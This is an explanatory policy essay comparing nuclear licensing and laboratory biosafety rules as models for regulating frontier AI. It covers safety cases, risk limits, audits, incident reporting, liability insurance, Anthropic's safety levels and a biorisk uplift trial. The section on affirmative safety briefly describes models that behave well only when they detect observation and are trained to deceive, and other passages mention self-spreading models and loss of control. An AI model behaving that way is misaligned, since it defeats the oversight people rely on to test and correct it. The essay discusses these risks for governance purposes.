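The NRC licenses individual plants mainly on whether they meet detailed engineering rules, for instance on backup cooling. It uses these numerical goals to help decide how strict those rules should be, which people who want to copy the numbers often overlook. According to an NRC document from the 1990s, staff should apply the goals generally and "not to make specific licensing decisions". The NRC's *Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* adds that the goals describe plants on average.

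Once a plant is running, the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors on site to visit the control room and read the operators' logbooks. Operators must report certain events within 1 to 24 hours, depending on how serious they are, even if nobody was in danger. In 2024, for example, a Connecticut plant reported that a secondary containment system had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The NRC can also shut down a plant, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

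### Making the developer prove its case

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the same burden of proof on AI developers. A regulator would list the main dangers and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk model, a company would have to show that the model's risks are below every limit. It would do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As an illustration, the paper suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

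Wasil and his co-authors describe three sources of technical evidence: a model's behaviour, its internal workings and the developer's account of how it was trained. Behaviour alone is not enough, because a model might follow instructions only when it detects that someone is watching. They therefore suggest testing whether a developer can examine the internals of models that behave identically and pick out those trained to deceive. They admitted in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. A company would also need to show good security, an emergency plan and a *safety culture*, in which staff put safety first and feel able to report problems.

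This is much stricter than the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which is voluntary and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, are more doubtful about testing AI against written rules. Engineers specify what a reactor's parts should do, whereas a model's behaviour emerges from training in ways its developers cannot fully predict. Judge and his co-authors still want a single expert authority that licenses developers, requires them to disclose training data and modelling details, and can intervene quickly. In the longer term, they hope for new kinds of AI that can be mathematically proven safe.

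The American government has already intervened quickly without a licensing system. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The episode raised questions about the government's evidence and how anyone could challenge the order. A licensing law could specify in advance what evidence such an order needs and who reviews it.

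### From a reactor's limit to a developer's

Suppose a regulator wants frontier AI to cause catastrophes no more often than American reactors would under the proposed limit on large releases.

1. For about 100 reactors, one release per million reactor-years means a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release somewhere in the country each year.
2. If five frontier developers share that total equally, each may run a risk of 1 in 50,000 per year.
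3. Suppose the only danger is that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. The yearly risk is then roughly *A* × *S* × *H*. *A* is the number of serious attempts to get the model's help each year, *S* is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt, and *H* is the chance that the help leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.
4. If *A* is 10 and *H* is 1 in 100, the safeguards may fail no more than once in 5,000 attempts. If *A* is 100 and *H* is 1 in 10, they may fail no more than once in 500,000.

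Nobody knows which of these two sets of guesses is closer to the truth, but one requires safeguards a hundred times as reliable as the other does.

| Input | Counterpart at a power plant | Can anyone estimate it for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year (*A*) | How often the plant loses outside power | Not reliably, because companies see only the attempts they detect |
| Chance that safeguards fail (*S*) | Chance that the backup generators fail | Partly, through testing |
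| Chance that help leads to catastrophe (*H*) | Chance that damaged fuel leads to a release | Not yet, because experiments have to use harmless substitutes |
| Size of the catastrophe | Spread of radioactive material | Only very roughly |

Even *S* is difficult to estimate. To be 95% confident that safeguards fail less than once in 5,000 attempts, testers would need about 15,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real attacks. Unlike backup generator failures, attacks change as attackers try new methods, and once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it.

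In step 1, an AI disaster is assumed to be no worse than a large release. If it would kill 1,000 times as many people, each developer's limit would have to fall to 1 in 50 million to keep the expected number of deaths the same. For loss of control, the regulator could not write down the formula, because researchers don't agree on the steps that would lead to it.

The 1 in 100,000 limit that Wasil and his co-authors suggest also lacks a time period. If it applies to each developer each year, it is twice as strict as the limit in step 2. But if it applies to each new model, and five developers each release ten models a year, it allows a total risk of 1 in 2,000 per year.

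The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found methods for assessing general-purpose AI too immature for good quantitative analysis. This is a serious objection to numerical limits, but a less serious one to licensing itself. The United States began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, but the first big probabilistic study of reactor accidents appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. For about three decades, officials relied mainly on engineering rules and judgement.

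Nuclear regulators knew that the danger was radioactive material in the core, so they could require several barriers around it. AI regulators do not agree on how a disaster would begin. They could still start with rules that an inspector can check without calculating a probability, such as strict limits on who can copy a model's weights, or a test environment with no route to the internet. The second rule would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Such rules would make particular accidents less likely, but a company could obey all of them and still be unable to show that its model is safe.

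### Who should do the checking?

Written standards for AI go out of date quickly. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, give four reasons:

- Companies keep changing their systems. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and learned to handle images.
- Larger models can acquire abilities that nobody predicted.
- People find new ways to use and misuse a model.
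- Other technology changes too. A model that is no help to a bioterrorist today might become dangerous when combined with better biological design software.

They therefore propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, as accounting boards do. Auditors would examine the whole process of building a model and the company's safety culture, because some problems, such as secret tampering with the training data, don't show in the finished model.

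*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) asks whether governments or private firms should carry out the audits. It compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, from aircraft certification to radio equipment. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was expensive, and where auditors saw sensitive information. Nuclear cybersecurity is one such case. For radio devices, private firms do most of the checking under government supervision.

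This suggests that, for AI, public bodies should carry out the most sensitive tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could review company procedures and security, and run tests that need only a model's answers. Stein and his co-authors estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. They did not measure which regimes work best, so the usual government practice they describe may not be the best one.

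A company that chooses and pays its private auditor can replace a strict one. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight body that would accredit auditors, withdraw their credentials and fine them for serious violations. It would be modeled on the board that has supervised American company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

Public inspectors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect, a problem called *regulatory capture*. According to NRC (2022), resident inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose existing relationships with its staff, and are discouraged from attending social events with them. These precautions don't protect decisions made at headquarters from company influence. In late 2001, NRC staff prepared an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency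 let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to delay.

Regulatory capture could be worse in AI than in nuclear power. An agency would depend on a few companies for information about their models, and those companies can offer its best experts much higher salaries. Rotating inspectors between developers would help less if there were only five developers.

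### Learning from accidents

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting system linked to safety cases. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case" explaining why the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the power grid, then finds that it has helped someone do so. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack failed. The agency could coordinate the response, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

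This definition is clearer than the OECD's definition of a hazard, under which staff must judge whether an event "could plausibly" cause serious harm. But Ortega acknowledges that it gives companies an incentive to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release to make sure it covers the main dangers. The proposal also applies only to publicly released models. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI would not have had to report it. Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use, and after 2026 it is hard to see why a law would leave those cases out.

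In nuclear power and aviation, reports can lead to better rules. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. AI has several public incident databases, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that they lack specialist investigators like those in aviation. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the databases also rely on voluntary reports and use different definitions.

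Companies may hide accidents if a report could be used against them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the American aviation regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU's reporting rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators.

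### Making developers insure against catastrophe

Ordinary lawsuits give companies a weak incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would deal with this by borrowing from nuclear law. The developer's liability for a catastrophe would be:

- *strict*, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless;
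- *exclusive*, so they could sue only the developer, and its suppliers would not need to buy insurance against the same event;
- *limited*, so that insurers could offer cover at an affordable price.

Developers would have to buy insurance. Trout expects the company that most underestimates the danger to move fastest, and a premium would make it pay for some of that danger in advance. The premium would depend heavily on the estimated risk, as the calculation in step 2 shows. If the cap were $200 billion, a figure Trout mentions, a fair premium would be $4 million a year for a developer with a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of reaching it, and $200 million a year for one with a 1 in 1,000 risk. Insurers would have as much trouble as regulators estimating the risk, and would probably charge extra for the uncertainty.

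Trout thinks insurers would also inspect AI developers and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the utility's top executives. This is good evidence that private inspectors can be tough, although these inspectors had the threat of government action behind them.

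The cap is more questionable because victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it, which makes a low cap a subsidy for the industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the American nuclear industry's liability, now to about $16 billion per accident, and the Fukushima disaster cost many times that. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that Europe's Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million of national cover and €300 million of international cover. It also warns of disputes over what would count as an insurable AI incident.

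Strict liability is easier to combine with honest reporting than it may seem, because victims don't have to prove carelessness, so a company has less to lose by describing its own mistakes. The company could still be reluctant to report evidence that its model caused the harm.

### What the law requires now

Governments have adopted several parts of this model, but not the licence itself.

| Measure | Main content | Status |
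|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Binding |
| EU code of practice | A detailed way for developers to show that they comply with the Act | Voluntary |
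| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits | Binding |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A federal process for frontier models | Voluntary |
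| OpenAI's September 2026 paper on safety cases for training | Applies safety cases to the training stage | Voluntary |

The Commission has the power most like the NRC's, because it can take a model off the European market. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said it will focus on whether companies that signed the code are following it. LawAI also says it is unclear whether developers must report cybersecurity breaches, and argues that they should. Stolen weights are among the most important things for a regulator to know about, so the law should be clear on this.

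None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. California came closer to having a dedicated regulator in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. According to *Historical Lessons for AI Regulation* (2026), the bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to supervise the rules and help decide which models they covered.

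OpenAI's paper rightly focuses on the period before release, when several of the year's worst incidents happened. But a company that both writes and judges its own safety case does not meet the nuclear standard, which requires an outside body with the power to reject the case.

### Would licensing keep small companies out?

A company with billions in revenue can afford safety cases, audits and insurance more easily than a new competitor. Trout accepts that liability would create a barrier to entry, but cites scholars who expect frontier AI to be highly concentrated anyway. Legislators can also exempt smaller firms, as California does by applying its main duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The exemption works only while dangerous abilities remain expensive to develop.

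Biometric Update summarises a narrower alternative to licensing proposed by Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. These duties would apply only if a model has serious cyber abilities and people are foreseeably exposed to them. This would spare most small developers, but the regulator would have less opportunity to stop a dangerous model before its release.

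Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. NuScale spent about $500 million preparing an application for a new reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. A frontier AI developer would replace its models many times in those six years.

A regulator could license the developer instead of each model. Nuclear rules let operators make some changes without prior approval, as long as the changes would increase the risk of an accident by no more than a minimal amount. An AI developer could likewise make small updates freely and seek approval for large ones, but it is hard to tell before training whether an update will be small or large.

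## The case for rules taken from laboratory biology

The main reason to think that biology is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear power is that both bacteria and AI models can be copied. A licence covers what a developer does in its own data centres, but not a copy of the model on someone else's servers. Biologists have always had this problem, because a thief can grow any amount of a bacterium from a single vial. It rarely arises with nuclear reactors, which stay where their owners built them.

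Pathogens and model weights are both cheap to store. A freezer holds a large collection of pathogens, and a few hard drives hold a frontier model. Ordinary research can also produce dangerous pathogens and models by accident, whereas nobody enriches uranium to weapons grade unintentionally. A virologist who studies how flu spreads may end up with a strain that spreads better, and a company that trains a model to write software may find that it has also become good at breaking into computers. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) quotes a warning from the 1970s by Sydney Brenner, a pioneer of molecular biology, that accidents in his field, unlike car accidents, replicate themselves and could be contagious.

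Model weights fit Brenner's description less well because a file, unlike a bacterium, normally needs someone to copy it. This could change. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) listed models that become autonomous enough to spread by themselves as one of two main sources of catastrophic risk, along with deliberate misuse.

The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much it costs to build a dangerous AI model. Vermeer suggests that the approach governments took to genetic engineering might suit AI that is accessible but may pose great risks. Inspectors can visit every developer if only five companies can ever build a dangerous model, but if a university department can train one, the rules have to work in thousands of places, as laboratory safety rules do.

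Fewer scholars have worked out the biological comparison in detail than the nuclear one. Hatz finds that nuclear models appear to dominate AI governance, particularly in proposals about global catastrophes, and the best-known borrowing from biology is a company's policy.

### Asilomar and the guidelines that followed

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacterium might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. He contacted Berg, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later, another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal DNA in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial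 Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that Morrow's experiment increased the fear of an accident and the hope of profit.

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily pause certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 150 people, including a few journalists and lawyers, met at Asilomar to decide whether to end the pause, according to Michigan Public (2025).

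They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers described four grades:

- *Minimal risk.* Staff wear laboratory coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at work.
- *Low risk.* Only laboratory staff may enter. They stop using their mouths to draw liquid into pipettes, and use safety cabinets for procedures that might release droplets.
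- *Moderate risk.* Staff wear gloves to handle infectious material, and lower air pressure keeps air from flowing out of the room. The engineered organisms must be poor at multiplying outside the laboratory.
- *High risk.* Air locks separate the laboratory from other areas, staff shower on leaving, and equipment treats the exhaust air and waste.

They put off some experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

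The most inventive safeguard was to work with bacteria so weakened that they would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The participants expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The nearest AI counterpart would be to leave the most dangerous material, such as papers on how to enhance viruses, out of a model's training data. The participants insisted that researchers test weakened organisms before relying on them. A developer would need to be just as careful, because a thief could retrain the model on the missing papers.

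The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, gave the agreement force by issuing guidelines in 1976 and requiring every institution it funded to follow them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies complied voluntarily. The NIH later relaxed many of the rules as scientists learned that they had greatly overestimated the danger.

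Governments cannot enforce AI safety rules by withholding research funding, as they can in laboratory biology, because frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers. A government could refuse to buy from a developer that ignored safety rules, but a company with billions in other revenue might accept the loss.

The 1974 pause has also been hard to repeat in AI. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. The scientists who called for the 1974 pause asked for much less. They wanted to stop only a few kinds of experiment, some of which they would have carried out themselves.

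### What the conference left out

Commercial interests were already present in 1975. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg knew about it before the conference he helped organise. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, people would have seen the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves as a way to get rich quickly. A team at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi finds little evidence that anyone regulated the technology effectively during these races. This is a bad sign for AI, where the commercial race was under way before most safety rules existed.

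The participants did not discuss weapons either. According to Cobb, the recent Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with the subject. But the Soviet Union had just started a secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

Some critics objected that the discussion was too narrow. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in the same year that the conference had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications (quoted by the French campaign site Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner described the focus as "on the means, not the ends" (quoted by GMWatch, another campaign site, 2025).

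The public had more influence the next year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research. The city council held hearings, paused the riskier work and appointed a board of residents with little or no training in genetics. After several months of study, the board recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* suggests that the history of the hearings may help with governing AI. The episode is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk if they get enough time and help.

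The fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference brought new debate. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the organisation of an anniversary summit, told participants that people remember the conference as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

Imperiale and Casadevall call the Asilomar conference "a remarkable success story" and credit the research it allowed with producing human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. But Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, considers its main legacy to be the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule. Hurlbut thinks this idea may have protected scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually made people distrust them. Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the conference may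 have kept scientists from taking the concerns of the global public seriously, as Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports. An essay on a science blog, Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), describes the scientists as performing responsibility by announcing their own restraint before anyone could impose it. AI companies that publish voluntary safety policies could be suspected of doing the same.

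The organisers of the 2025 summit tried to include groups that had been missing in 1975. About 300 people came from six continents, including activists, artists and researchers from China, which had sent nobody to the earlier meeting. They published 27 "entreaties", each backed by at least a tenth of those present, and the most detailed was about AI in biotechnology. But they reached no single conclusion, whereas the participants in 1975 settled one narrow question with a vote. Organisers of AI summits must also choose how broad to make their meetings. They could ask specialists to settle a narrow technical matter, such as how to secure model weights, and leave the question of which risks are acceptable to a much wider group.

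### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of the first people to work with recombinant DNA were biochemists, who had less experience of handling biological hazards than microbiologists. Containment levels gave them instructions they could follow without being experts on infection. American laboratories now use four biosafety levels. The required level depends on the work as well as the organism, so growing a pathogen in large quantities may require a higher level than testing a patient's sample for it.

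Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on biosafety levels in September 2023. Like a biosafety level, an ASL is strictly a set of safeguards, though people also use the term to describe the models that need those safeguards.

| Level | Biosafety: typical organism and main precautions | Anthropic's 2023 policy: type of model and main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli*; ordinary good practice on an open bench | A chess program, or a language model from 2018; no special safeguards |
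| 2 | *Salmonella*; restricted access, and cabinets for work that might release droplets | A model with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use to an attacker; security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium, which spreads through the air; inward airflow, and all open work in cabinets | A model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act autonomously at a low level; security that criminal groups are unlikely to beat, and intensive testing by experts |
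| 4 | Ebola virus; air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, and showers on leaving | Undefined, but Anthropic promised to define it before training a level 3 model |

Anthropic applied the levels to two kinds of risk. Containment safeguards addressed the danger of merely possessing a model, which might escape or be stolen, while deployment safeguards addressed the danger of letting people use it. The company promised to pause if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it could meet the matching safeguards. Company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

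In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with what it called "a comprehensive rewrite". The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument that a model is safe, and no longer matches each future ability to a fixed set of safeguards. This approach is closer to the safety cases in licensing proposals than to a biosafety manual. The policy still uses the old name for its "ASL-3 protections", which the company promises to maintain or improve. Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk from its models, and goals for improving safety that it describes as "not hard commitments".

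The more important change is to the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

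The change is particularly striking because Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy that a level could fall if defences improved, but that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own. The new argument is reasonable if rivals would race ahead. But the government or funder of a laboratory that works with Ebola would not let it relax its precautions just because a foreign laboratory had. Anthropic itself says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether those arguments are good enough.

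### Measuring the hazard after the work

Biologists know roughly how dangerous tuberculosis is before handling it, while AI developers learn what a model can do by training it and then testing it. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, noting that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas its own higher safety levels were for systems that nobody had built. At Britain's AI safety summit that year, Anthropic compared AI to a car industry in which any new model might suddenly gain a dangerous ability.

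The contrast is weaker for new organisms. The scientists at Asilomar did not know what their creations would do, and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, heckled that they couldn't even measure the risks. The scientists responded by starting with stricter precautions and planning to adjust them as they learned more. Anthropic's scheme worked in the opposite direction, keeping a model at a lower level until tests gave warning signs. The company planned to test during training as well as at the end, which gave it some margin. It moved closer to the Asilomar approach in May 2025, when it applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

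Such things are difficult to rule out. The risk from a model depends partly on how much it would help an amateur in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to eight weeks in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Half could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Without a teacher or written instructions, participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

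| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| People who completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| People who completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The internet group did slightly better on the core tasks, but nine successes are far too few to show that AI is useless. Because nearly everyone failed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have reduced success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise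 from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Some other results suggest that AI helped modestly. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. This fits the idea that much laboratory skill is tacit and that people learn it better by watching than by reading.

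The trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. Hong and his co-authors warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. A real attack would be harder in one way, because the attacker would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory. But a real attacker might be better at using AI than the participants, who had four hours of training.

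Other evidence does not settle the matter either. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available science did not support popular fears about AI and biological risk. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report that frontier systems have beaten experts on some computer-based tests, but that physical laboratory work remains a substantial barrier. Developers may be too strict if they base their safeguards on the computer tests, but they will probably act too late if they wait for a large laboratory trial. Excessive strictness is easier to correct, as the NIH showed when it relaxed its guidelines.

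### Reviewing experiments, listing pathogens and screening orders

Biology also has rules about which experiments people may do and who may obtain the materials. By 2011, two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resist treatment. If a project involved both a listed pathogen or toxin and a listed kind of experiment, the institution and the funder had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which could change the experiment or how the scientists reported it. Officials issued a broader policy to replace this one in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered them to replace the 2024 policy.

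Stanford has tried a similar review for AI. From 2020, applicants for certain grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI had to explain how their research might harm society and what they would do about it, and received no money until reviewers were satisfied. Frontier developers do not need these grants, so anyone reviewing their work would need the legal power to delay a training run. Reviewers would also have less specific plans to assess, because developers often train a model to be better at almost everything, whereas a virologist can usually say what an experiment is meant to change. Review would work best for experiments that deliberately give a model a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, so that researchers can learn to detect it.

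Lists of controlled pathogens are a second precaution. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with no good reason to have plague bacteria, ordered some by post. Congress then required officials to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens, and extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories must now register before holding any of more than 60 listed organisms and toxins, and the FBI vets the people who have access.

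The AI counterpart is a threshold that decides which models need special treatment. Legislators have mainly used training compute, which is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, a bit like controlling every organism whose genome exceeds a certain length. Anthropic uses abilities instead. One of its thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Such abilities are much more closely related to danger, but deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold requires the kind of evidence that was hard to obtain in Hong's trial.

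An attacker could avoid the list by ordering DNA and building the pathogen from it. Canadian researchers showed this was possible by making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered. Many suppliers therefore compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that customers have a legitimate purpose. Much of this screening is voluntary, so a buyer can look for a less careful supplier.

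DNA screening has two counterparts in AI. One is checking who rents large amounts of compute. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train powerful models. The other is checking what people ask a model. Anthropic uses automated filters to block dangerous requests, and exempts some trusted users, much as a DNA supplier might approve an order from a vaccine laboratory. But someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filters.

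DNA screening can also reduce the danger from AI directly, because someone who gets perfect instructions from a chatbot still needs the material. But AI may weaken this defence, as Chan and colleagues report that frontier systems have beaten experts on tests of evading DNA screening. They propose several layers of protection, with duties that increase as models become more capable, so that an attacker who gets past one safeguard still faces the others. This is more promising than relying on the AI developer alone, and governments could improve DNA screening without waiting for agreement on how to regulate models.

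### A ban without inspectors

A government that wants biological weapons can exempt its own scientists from all these rules. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids the weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987, states have been supposed to report each year on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. In 2006 they set up a support unit with three full-time staff, mainly to help with these reports.

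The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a large scale. Its Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024). It produced large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States had no right to send inspectors to check. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

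Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect Biopreparat on the lack of verification, and conclude that any AI agreement will need strong verification. They are probably right about AI, but inspectors might still have missed much of Biopreparat, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Regular visits would at least have made the programme harder to hide.

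States tried to add inspections. A group of experts began to study methods in 1991, and from 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still hide significant work at sites it did not have to declare. The Americans also worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets.

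These two objections are hard to meet together, because inspectors with enough access to find a hidden weapons programme would also see more of a drug company's business. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem, since an inspector who can examine a developer's code and weights can catch more violations but could also leak more. The Americans had good reason to call the protocol imperfect, but its failure left the treaty with no inspections at all, and an imperfect protocol might well have been better.

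Defenders of the treaty reply that a norm can be useful even if nobody checks compliance. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there were no documented biological attacks by one state on another in the treaty's first 50 years. The treaty may not deserve most of the credit, however. Such attacks were also rare before 1975, with Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War as the main exception. Biological weapons are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States had already decided to give up its own in 1969.

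The norm probably did make a difference in other ways. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which made the work slower and more expensive. The defectors' evidence was also much more damaging because their government had signed a ban. A similar norm for AI could help where states gain little from breaking it. For example, few governments would want to sell the public a model that gives instructions for making a pandemic virus. Such a norm would be much less reliable if a state expected a secret training run to give it a decisive military advantage.

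The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept its promise. Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had stopped more than 20 years earlier but had no accepted way to prove it. A country that honoured an agreement not to train certain AI models would have the same difficulty, and its rivals might assume it was cheating and break the agreement themselves.

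## The case against both comparisons

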